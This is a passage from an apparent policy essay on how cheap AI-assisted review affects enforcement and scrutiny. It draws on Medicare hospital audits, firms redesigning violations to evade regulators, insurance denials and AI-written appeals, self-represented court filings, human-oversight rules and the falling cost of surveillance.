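The Fresno results support much of this. Fines a quarter of the size ($12.50 and $25) would have kept nearly all of the benefit. Metering reduced water use by a similar percentage in richer and poorer households. But smaller fines didn't noticeably reduce the calls, so people seem to have objected more to being caught than to the amount. A higher limit reduced both the calls and the water saved. The council relaxed the rules and banned meter-based fines in the same vote, so nobody knows whether metering would have survived under the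 relaxed rules.

### Medicare's hospital audits

The strongest evidence for more monitoring comes from hospitals. In 2011 Medicare began to let four private firms, each covering one region of the country, take back payments for unnecessary hospital stays. An algorithm flagged suspicious claims, and then a nurse or medical coder usually read the patient's records. That year, 37% of these reviews found that Medicare had paid too much, 6% that it had paid too little, and 57% found nothing wrong. The firms kept 9% to 12.5% of what they recovered. A hospital that lost a case had to return the payment but faced no further penalty.

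Some of these firms audited much more than others, so Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional border. For example, one hospital in Oklahoma had 1.4% of its admissions audited in 2011, while its neighbors across the border in Kansas averaged 5.4%. The two sides had followed similar trends until then. She also estimated each hospital's exposure from the audit rates of other hospitals in its state, so that a firm's suspicions about a particular hospital wouldn't distort the result.

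Hospitals admitted 1.1% fewer Medicare patients in 2011, and 1.9% fewer by 2012, for each extra percentage point of their admissions that the firms audited in 2011. The reduction persisted after audits became much rarer, whereas WISeR's effect on back injections more than halved within six months.

The savings per hospital from that extra percentage point, added up to 2015, were as follows.

| | Amount |
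|---|---|
| Medicare's spending on the audits | $88,000 |
| Payments Medicare took back and kept | $232,000 |
| Payments avoided because hospitals admitted fewer patients | about $1.85 million |
| Hospitals' extra administrative spending | about $450,000 |

Medicare saved about $24 for each dollar it spent, and 89% of the saving came from deterrence. In 2014 Medicare offered to return part of the money it had reclaimed to hospitals that dropped their appeals, and the $24 estimate assumes that it gave back 68%. Shi's higher estimate of $29 assumes that Medicare kept everything it reclaimed, and deterrence then accounts for about 72% of the saving.

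Recovered payments alone would have brought in about $2.60 per dollar on the lower estimate. Medicare's own evaluations counted only those payments, so they missed most of what the program achieved. The ratio of deterrence to recovery varies a great deal between settings, so an agency can't assume that a ratio measured elsewhere applies to its own program. Shi cites one study of tax audits that found 42 cents of deterrence for each dollar of adjustment, and one of whistleblower lawsuits that found about seven dollars for each dollar of settlement.

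Fewer admissions would be bad if the patients had needed them. Shi tested whether they had, using a 2013 rule that barred the firms from questioning the need for any stay that crossed two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. Someone who arrived at 11 p.m. could cross two midnights in little more than a day, while someone who arrived at 1 a.m. needed nearly two. The later patient was therefore more likely to face an audit, for a reason unrelated to health.

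Shi used Florida records from before and after the rule began to compare patients who arrived in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after. Hospitals became less likely to admit the later arrivals, by up to 25% for those of moderate severity. Those patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This is good evidence that the audits mostly discouraged stays of little value, but it doesn't prove that nobody was harmed, because the data don't record deaths and a patient can get worse at home without going back.

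Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved through the audits, or about five dollars for each dollar Medicare spent on them. Most of this spending came in a single burst in 2011, and some of it paid for software that checks a patient's record against the insurer's coverage rules. Hospitals that already had this software accounted for the fall in admissions after midnight, which suggests that it helped them decide whom not to admit.

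Society's return is also lower than Medicare's $24, because part of each payment Medicare avoids is profit that the hospital loses. If half of each avoided payment would have covered real costs of care, the avoided stays saved about $925,000 in resources, while Medicare and the hospital together spent about $540,000. That is a return of about 1.7 to one instead of 24 to one, before subtracting the cost of any treatment that patients received instead of a stay.

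At its peak the program audited only 4% of admissions, but it changed hospitals' behavior for years. Near-certain detection in Fresno had a smaller effect. Hospitals employ staff to respond to audits, and a rejected stay could cost a hospital thousands of dollars. A Fresno household risked $50 and had to work out how to reprogram its sprinklers, which 98 callers asked the city to help with that summer.

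Hospitals and their trade groups also complained about Medicare's audit program, and Medicare paused it to look into the complaints. By 2015 the audits were far below their peak.

### When firms redesign the violation

Hospitals and households mostly responded to detection by doing less of what the reviewer penalized. A dishonest firm can instead change the violation until the reviewer no longer recognizes it. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a game in which a regulator commits to a detection technology and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again.

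In the game, the firm either complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognizes it and then stops, or keeps redesigning forever, depending on how good detection is.

A simplified version with made-up figures shows why. Suppose a fraudulent advertising scheme earns $10,000 a week, the fine is $30,000 and a redesign costs $20,000. If the regulator takes T weeks on average to recognize each version, starting the scheme pays when

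10,000 × T > 30,000,

or when T is more than three weeks. Redesigning it after a fine pays when

10,000 × T > 30,000 + 20,000,

or when T is more than five weeks.

| Average time to recognition | What the firm does | Cases per year | Weeks of harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | Redesigns after every fine | about 5 | 52 |
| 6 weeks | Redesigns after every fine | about 9 | 52 |
| 4 weeks | Stops after the first fine | 1 | 4 |
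| 2 weeks | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that cuts its detection time from ten weeks to six handles nearly twice as many cases but prevents no harm. Jin and colleagues call this congestion, and they conclude that a partial investment in AI monitoring can produce it instead of deterrence. Harm falls only when detection is faster than a threshold, which is five weeks in this example. AI can also help the firm by making redesigns cheaper. If a redesign costs only $2,000, the threshold falls to 3.2 weeks, and a regulator that needs four weeks must again pursue one new version after another.

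Precision matters as much as the amount of scanning when people have to confirm each flag. Suppose 100 firms are running such schemes, the software produces more flags than anyone can read, and the staff can read 100 a week. If one flag in ten is real, the staff recognize ten schemes a week, and an average scheme lasts about ten weeks. If one in four is real, they recognize 25 a week, and the average falls to four weeks. Better precision would move the regulator from the top row of the table to the third with no extra staff or scanning.

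Jin and colleagues have not tested these conclusions on data. They depend on the model's assumptions that the firm is calculating, that it knows roughly how fast the regulator works, and that the fine has a ceiling. A $120,000 fine would make the scheme unprofitable even at ten weeks, but courts limit penalties, and a firm that can vanish may never pay one. As detection improves, fines for careless householders should fall, as the Fresno case suggests, but fines for people who keep redesigning a fraud may need to rise.

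The model also assumes that catching one version doesn't help the regulator catch the next. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026), another theoretical paper, examines a reviewer that learns from past infractions. If the reviewer checks only when a check has an immediate benefit, its records are worthless. If it also checks in order to learn, people expect it to stay vigilant, so they break the rules less often. A regulator might also make its methods harder to predict. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates a regulator that randomizes its audit margins and watches for the harm itself as well as rule-breaking.

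People don't always find ways around the rules when detection is near certain. Fresno households could have moved their watering to permitted nights and used as much water as before, but they didn't. Shi checked whether hospitals were gaming the two-midnights rule by recording false arrival times or keeping patients longer, and found no sign of either.

It is more likely where the violation is the whole business. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article that makes the same argument about thresholds, gives phishing, robocalls and investment scams as examples. Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, but that count doesn't show whether it was driving scammers away or the same scammers kept coming back with new ads.

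### Cheaper compliance

AI can also make it cheaper to follow the rules. Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown, predicts in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will make compliance so cheap that most regulations should count as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm argues that compliance work is mostly reading rules, assessing risks, summarizing documents and writing reports, which language models already do well. If that is right, meeting the expense department's demand for receipts and explanations would take honest employees very little effort, since their own software would supply both.

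The claim is narrower than it sounds because Ohm defines the burden as the paperwork and the judgment that goes into it, leaving out what people give up by behaving differently. Fresno's rule involved almost no paperwork, but it left households with browner lawns. Similarly, the hospitals' administrative costs rose for only about a year, but each extra percentage point of auditing left their Medicare inpatient revenue 2.8% lower in 2013. Ohm's definition would count the administrative costs but not the lost revenue.

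Ohm also accepts that some work will be hard to automate, such as board scrutiny or public consultation, and warns that legislators may write more complicated laws once machines can handle them. One of Ohm's examples shows how automated reading can increase what the law requires. European copyright rules let owners of images opt out of data mining in a "machine readable" way. A court in Hamburg held that terms of service in ordinary language could qualify, because software can now interpret them. A firm that collects images may therefore have to read the terms of every site it visits, which would have been impractical when people did the reading.

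O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, share much of Ohm's optimism but expect more costs to remain after automation, because software can't do physical work, replace a person whose involvement the law requires, or shorten a mandatory six-month wait. They focus mainly on rules for AI developers, but the argument applies to other industries. The savings would matter most to small firms. On a Lawfare podcast about the paper, one of them said that updating a privacy policy would cost around $5,000 in legal fees for a startup that typically spends about $55,000 a month in total.

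They also point out that a rule can take effect before software exists that would make it cheap. They propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until officials find that a tool can check compliance accurately and at or below a set price. Their sample clause caps error rates at 1% and the price at $10,000 per check. They acknowledge that the harm may arrive before the tool does. They also suggest that regulators could make fewer inspections of firms that use approved tools. That would save both sides money, provided the tools are hard to fool. If a model can write any document a reviewer might ask for, a complete file is weaker evidence that the firm did the work.

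Cheaper compliance can offset the effect of cheaper evasion on how quickly a regulator must act. Suppose a firm gains $10,000 a week from a violation, $4,000 of it by skipping work that its honest competitors do. If AI makes that work almost free, the violation is worth only $6,000 a week, and the regulator can take up to 8.3 weeks to recognize each redesigned version and still deter the firm. If AI also cuts the cost of a redesign to $2,000, the limit falls to 5.3 weeks, close to the original five. A scammer has no honest version of the business to make cheaper, so only the cost of redesign falls, and the regulator has to recognize each new scam within 3.2 weeks.

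## Appeals and the cost of contesting a decision

When a reviewer wrongly refuses an honest claim, the refusal stands unless the claimant contests it. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay an $80 laboratory bill that the policy covers. The patient has to find the policy, ask the doctor for a note, write a letter and chase the reply, which takes three hours. If an hour is worth $30 to the patient, the appeal costs $90, so it makes sense to pay the bill even if the appeal is certain to succeed. Contesting a decision is worthwhile when

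sum refused × chance of winning > cost of the appeal.

With an even chance of winning, the patient should let anything under $180 go.

An insurer could wrongly refuse a million small bills without losing an appeal if no patient contests them. Larger refusals draw appeals, but the people who appeal are not a random sample, so the *reversal rate* (the share of appeals that succeed) can differ from the *error rate* (the share of refusals that are wrong). If an insurer wrongly refuses 300 of 1,000 expensive treatments, its error rate is 30%. Even if appeals always reach the right answer, its reversal rate could be higher or lower, depending on who appeals.

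| Who appeals | Appeals | Refusals reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | – |
| 20% of those wrongly refused, 2% of the rest | 74 | 60 | 81% |
| Everybody | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The error rate is 30% in every row. If appealing were so easy that everyone did it, the reversal rate would fall from 81% to 30%, even though the insurer would be correcting five times as many mistakes.

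### How often patients appeal and win

In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance, denied about 85 million in-network claims (19%) for care that patients had already received. Patients appealed about 263,000 of those denials, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that private Medicare plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) for approval before treatment.

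The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined nursing facility requests that 19 companies handled in June 2024. Those companies cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). Another HHS OIG report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two kinds of more expensive care, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the appeal rate for each.

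| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least in part | Refusals reversed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, bills after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 1 |
| Traditional Medicare, prior approval, 2022 | 6.4% | 29% | 18 |
| Medicare Advantage, all prior approval, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 93 |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 171 |
| Medicare Advantage, rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 133 |
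| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 130 |

For nursing facilities, insurers reversed 171 of every 1,000 refusals on appeal and upheld nine. Nobody appealed the other 820, so the error rate could have been anywhere from about 17%, if all of those refusals were correct, to 99%, if all were wrong.

The 95% figure covers only refusals of nursing facility care that patients appealed. But in June 2026 the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) published a letter in which members of Congress questioned the WISeR program and applied the figure to all refused requests for care after a hospital stay. The inspector general concluded more narrowly that insurers had at first refused some patients care they needed, and that the refusals nobody appealed were a cause for concern. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, disputes the report, Connole writes.

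KFF offers two other explanations for high reversal rates. The original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied with the appeal. Or the insurer may give in because an unresolved appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would lower the plan's published quality rating. In both cases the refusal could have been defensible at the time. Even so, the initial refusals delayed care by an average of five to six days.

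The gap in appeal success between nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals suggests that selection alone doesn't explain how often appeals succeed. Much the same hospital staff presumably arrange both kinds of care and help patients appeal, so it would be odd if they chose almost only winning cases for nursing facilities and mostly losing ones for rehabilitation hospitals. More likely, the initial refusals for nursing facilities were weaker, or insurers conceded them sooner because less money was at stake. Traditional Medicare pays about $16,000 for a nursing facility stay and $24,000 for a rehabilitation stay. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the nH Predict tool, handled half of all nursing facility requests. It refused 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of the refusals that were appealed.

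Four in five patients didn't contest the refusal of a $16,000 stay, and three hours of paperwork can't explain why. Someone who is ready to leave the hospital may not be able to wait for an answer, and many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Patients with HealthCare.gov plans sought this outside review for about 4% of the refusals that insurers had upheld on appeal.

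### Software that writes the appeal

Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, gives away software that drafts appeals. According to HealthWell Foundation (2026), the patient, a relative or the doctor uploads the refusal letter and the plan documents, and the software searches the medical literature, the policy wording and the rules on appeals. It then drafts a letter for the patient to edit, all in under two minutes. If the appeal now takes 20 minutes in total, contesting an $80 refusal costs the patient $10 in time and is worth doing if the chance of success is above one in eight.

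Claimable charges $50 per case to appeal insurance denials with AI. That would be poor value for an $80 bill but trivial for a drug that costs thousands. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* says that the company limits its software to a curated set of studies, laws and past appeals to keep it from inventing evidence, and that the software can automate appeals for only 28 conditions and 90 treatments.

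Claimable reports that about three in four users get their refusals reversed. Counterforce puts its success rate at over 50%, compared with 40% for appeals in general, according to GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025). Neither figure establishes that the software caused the reversals, because people who look for such a tool probably have better cases than average, and Claimable chose the treatments it covers. Medicare Advantage members won 81% of their appeals in 2024, most of them presumably without any such tool. A fair test would offer the software to a randomly chosen half of the people who ask for help.

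The letters themselves seem good. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), a study of requests for approval rather than appeals, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average score of 11.98 out of 12. The letters were weak on administrative detail, and the study lists six categories of it that software must fetch from other systems. This gap is serious because administrative problems made up 25% of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for refusing claims in 2024, while medical necessity made up 5%. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) reports that some people who decide appeals pay little attention to the letter, so its quality has little effect on their decisions.

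Insurers have still adopted AI more widely than patients have. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that 84% of the 93 insurers surveyed by state regulators used AI or machine learning for some task. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* reports that 37% used it for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, such as understanding a diagnosis. The share who use them to contest a refusal must be much smaller. The software also can't help patients who don't know they can appeal.

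Suppose it did reach everyone. An insurer refuses 1,000 bills of $80, 300 of them wrongly, and nobody can tell in advance whether their own case is good. Each appeal takes $40 of a clinician's time to decide, as in the WISeR example.

| | Appeals | Insurer's cost of deciding them | Bills it then pays | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals take three hours | 0 | $0 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Software writes the appeals, clinicians decide them | 1,000 | $40,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 |
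| Software writes them and software decides them, at 12 cents each | 1,000 | $120 | $24,000 | $55,880 |

In the top row, each wrong refusal earns the insurer $80. In the middle row, it costs the insurer $40, because the insurer still pays the bill and has also paid a clinician. Cheap appeals therefore give it a reason to decide correctly the first time. In the bottom row, a wrong refusal costs the insurer 12 cents. Patients get their money back, but the insurer has almost no reason to be careful and a strong reason to automate.

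### When filing costs almost nothing

Other institutions have already faced sudden surges. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about five times its usual number of submissions, many of them machine-written, and temporarily stopped accepting new ones. Employers face a similar surge. The New York Times reported in 2025 that people were submitting about 11,000 job applications a minute on LinkedIn, 45% more than a year earlier.

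Besides the problem of volume, employers lose information they used to get from the effort an application took. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com. Before language models, employers were willing to pay much more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, and afterwards they were not. In a simulation where employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications, they hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often. The argument for prior authorization as an ordeal also relies on effort as a signal.

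American federal courts generally can't refuse cases, and only Congress can add judges. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analyzed about 4.6 million federal civil cases brought by people outside prison. For two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11% of these cases, but their share reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The growth came in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to set out a story in the proper form. There was essentially no growth in patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise.

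Everybody gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. They ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, and it flagged 1% in 2023 and 18% in early 2026. It wrongly flagged one of 800 complaints that predated the technology. These results and the pattern across types of case make AI the most likely explanation.

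The extra filings have increased the courts' work. Self-represented cases aren't ending any sooner, and more happens in each of them. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases had 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry, whether a motion, response, order or hearing, takes up court time.

The benefit to the new plaintiffs is less clear. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found the same surge in self-represented filings, from about 4,150 a quarter to 6,400, while filings by lawyers fell slightly. He then marked complaints as likely AI drafts if they combined unusually even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favor. The table covers complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court form.

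| | Likely AI drafts | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Filed by someone new to the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissed | 61% | 54% |
| Won, among cases that reached a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in win rates is far too small to mean anything, since only 47 of the likely AI drafts reached a clear judgment. The difference in dismissals is statistically solid, but it doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse. If chatbots help people file cases they would once have dropped, the new cases will be weaker on average, just as the reversal rate in the insurance example falls when everybody appeals. The figures also exclude recent cases that are still open, which may turn out differently.

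More people could still be winning. Cohen-Sasson points out that if the win rate is stable, 55% more filings would mean 55% more wins. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reads Shah and Levy's data more hopefully than they do, as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court without a lawyer. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it remains very rare for a self-represented litigant to win. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42% to 36%, so the new plaintiffs were more often able to pay the $405 filing fee than earlier ones.

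Arbel's 2025 law review essay, *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, predicts how courts will respond if AI keeps making it cheaper to sue. When new technology or social change has swamped the courts in the past, judges and legislators have adjusted what Arbel calls "legal thermostats". They can raise fees, demand more detail in a complaint, require stronger proof, or treat more losses as too small to justify a lawsuit. Each adjustment reduces the caseload by narrowing somebody's rights. For example, a patient who can now afford to sue over $80 might find that courts no longer hear disputes under $500.

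Arbel accepts that the old barriers did some good, since they also kept out suits meant to harass people, and he doesn't claim to know whether the boom will bring mostly good or bad cases. He considers raising the barriers again, waiting, banning or labeling AI filings, and spending far more on courts. He recommends that courts adopt AI themselves so they can handle more cases without reducing people's rights.

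Early results are encouraging but small. *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a tool that Stanford researchers built with the Los Angeles Superior Court for debt cases in which the defendant never responded. It checks the creditor's papers against the legal requirements and cites the document behind each finding. In a controlled study, people using it were about 6% more accurate and 26% faster. Even on the optimistic assumption that every self-represented case took 26% less time, 55% more filings would still mean about 15% more work.

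Debt cases show that making lawsuits cheaper to file also helps large plaintiffs. Debt collectors automated their lawsuits long before chatbots existed, and they win many by default because the debtor doesn't answer. A chatbot could help debtors write an answer, but only if they open the letter notifying them of the suit.

### Rules that keep a person in the process

Some laws deliberately keep refusals more expensive than software could make them, most often by requiring that a clinician decide. Medicare Advantage plans may not refuse care as medically unnecessary unless a health professional has reviewed the decision, and they may not rely on software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. CMS applies a similar rule to WISeR's vendors. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make such refusals. A 2025 Arizona law requires a health care provider to review each case independently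 before an insurer refuses it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights.

Other provisions in these laws help outsiders check the software. Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI, California requires periodic tests of its accuracy, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the system at any time. Inspectors may find little documentation, since Stanford HAI found that many insurers don't record how accurate their models are or test them for bias.

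The state laws have two large gaps. Nearly all cover only judgments about medical necessity, which accounted for one in twenty of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for refusing claims. An insurer can usually let software refuse a claim for a missing code or an excluded service. Federal law also generally exempts plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans, according to KFF. Those workers have a federal right to a "full and fair" review, but no federal guidance explains what that means when software reviews a claim. One case suggests an answer. The Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of refusing claims in bulk without assessing each one, and the administrator settled and set up a fund to compensate patients.

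The federal government may also weaken the state rules. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order alone can't cancel a state law.

Rules on reasons, notice and deadlines make it easier for patients to appeal. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* reports that since January 2026 a federal rule has required many insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse prior approval and to publish how often they refuse requests and lose appeals. A patient who learns that one test result is missing can send it in, whereas Dutch parents accused of childcare fraud often had to guess which document the authority wanted. Medicare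 Advantage plans must now also answer standard requests within seven days. Pennsylvania lets patients request an independent review through an online form, according to Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organization may still automate such a decision when a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

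Because of the word "solely", an organization could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Under European regulators' guidance, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, even when a bank employee formally refuses the loan.

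### Whether the signature means anything

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds signing each refusal, which cost about seven cents at an assumed $200 an hour. That is less than the list price of having GPT-5.5 read a long claim file. At the same rate, a $40 review would take 12 minutes. A rule that requires a signature but no minimum effort therefore lets the reviewer avoid nearly all of the cost the rule was meant to preserve.

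Time to review a case isn't enough if the software's answer sways the reviewer. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. These were specialists reading the images themselves, so a clinician who skims a summary next to a recommended refusal would probably do no better.

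Child welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a computer's risk score when they decided whether to investigate a family, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The screeners also used other information about each family, including what the caller had told them.

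Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Green argues that requiring it can make things worse, because it makes a faulty system look legitimate and gives the agency an employee to blame. The Allegheny result suggests that this is too pessimistic when people have their own evidence and the standing to disagree.

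To find out which description fits a particular insurer, insurance regulators could ask how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they overrule the software, though a low overrule rate could also mean that the software is very accurate. A better test would be to put into the clinicians' queue some refusals that the regulator knows are wrong, and count how many the clinicians catch.

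## Who gains power from cheap scrutiny

Nearly anyone can now buy an automated check for a cent, but what they can do with the result varies widely. An insurance regulator could plant wrong refusals in the clinicians' queue because it has legal authority over the insurer, while a patient with the same idea and better software would have no access to the queue.

An employee who suspects that the company has been underpaying overtime can have software read a year of payslips about as cheaply as the expense department's software reads a taxi claim. But the employee has only the payslips, while the company has the time-clock records and wrote the overtime policy. If the software finds $38 missing, the employee has to ask for it, whereas the expense department can simply refuse to pay a false $38 claim.

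Cheap review arguably favors whoever already holds the records, writes the rules and can impose the result. These advantages usually come together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters, but some reviewers have only one or two.

### Records, rules and the power to act

Records are the easiest advantage to redistribute, because a law or a design decision can change who has access to them. Britain's Parliament gave DWP a way to search claimants' bank accounts. Brazil publishes its legislators' expense claims, so any programmer can check them. Google used to keep a central record of where many of its users' phones had been, which police could demand with a warrant. In July 2025 it moved those records onto the phones. Google has said it can no longer answer such demands, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

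Records are also of limited use without the power to act on them. Flock Safety's license-plate cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month into a searchable national database, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. That is about 70 scans a month for every vehicle registered in the United States. But Flock can't stop a car itself, so it alerts the police.

Rules about evidence seem to give reviewers the most power. Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare agency couldn't change who was entitled to benefits, but they could decide what counted as proof, and that caused most of the harm. The French tax authority couldn't do this when it searched for undeclared swimming pools, so it gained revenue but little discretion over taxpayers.

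The ability to impose a result probably matters most. The IRS has vast records and can take money from wages, but it must first prove what someone owes, and the number of audits fell while its AI projects multiplied. An insurer that refuses a request or a benefits agency that stops a payment already has the money. Cheap review should therefore help reviewers that can withhold something more than those that must collect it.

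### When following someone cost $275 an hour

People worry most about cheap scrutiny by the state because governments can withhold or collect things and lock people up. One argument is that people used to be protected because watching them was expensive, much as the cost of reading a $38 claim protected the employee.

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) measured this protection in dollars by estimating what it would cost federal agents to follow a suspect secretly and continuously for 28 days. An agent costs about $50 an hour and a car about $5. Secret pursuit through city streets takes five cars with one agent each, one car for each direction and one to move ahead, so it costs $275 an hour. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, plus a $40 subscription.

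| Method | Cost of 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Two agents in a car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from Sprint, the cheapest carrier | $30 | $0.04 |

"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" proposed a rule of thumb for courts. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, should apply. The rule would cover the GPS tracker, which cut the cost almost 300-fold, but not the beeper, which cut it by a little over half.

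In the 1980s, the Supreme Court held that using a beeper to follow a car on public roads was not a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, and five justices concluded that such long tracking violates an expectation of privacy. Justice Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical."

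Bankston and Soltani admit that their tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They also compare each technique only with the generation before it, so two successive eightfold falls in cost would make tracking 64 times cheaper without triggering the rule. Their estimates cover the cost of collecting the data but not of reading it, which is the part that AI makes cheaper. A human agent who spent two working days on a month's GPS log would cost $800, more than three times as much as the tracking. A phone that records its position every two minutes produces about 20,000 points in 28 days, or perhaps 300,000 tokens, which GPT-5.4-mini could read for about 23 cents.

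Bankston and Soltani's rule wouldn't transfer well to reading by AI models. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price falls 13-fold a year, so every year's models would trigger the rule. Bankston and Soltani limited it to location tracking, though they hoped it would be useful elsewhere.

The Court has since gone further than *Jones*. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it held that police conduct a search when they get seven days of a suspect's phone location records from a carrier, partly because such records let them reconstruct anyone's past movements easily and cheaply. In *Chatrie*, decided in June 2026, police investigating a credit union robbery asked Google for data on every phone within 150 meters around the time of the crime. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, and the police narrowed the list to nine and then three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held that this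 too was a search, even though it covered only two hours. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was sufficient. Alito dissented, although the majority again relied on his words from *Jones*.

A warrant restores a little of the lost effort, since an officer has to write an application and a magistrate has to read it, but Google still received 982 of these area-wide warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Court also distinguished location data from bank records, which it regards as less revealing. Most records that tax and benefits agencies check are more like bank records, so these decisions probably do little to protect the people whose returns and claims those agencies review.

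### Vetting 55 million visa holders

Immigration control gives a government all three advantages. In August 2025 the State Department told the Associated Press that everyone with a valid US visa was subject to "continuous vetting" (*Trump administration vetting all 55 million U.S. visa holders in growing crackdown*). According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the vetting covers social media, criminal and immigration records from the person's home country, and violations of US law. The department looks for overstays, crimes, threats to public safety and support for terrorism.

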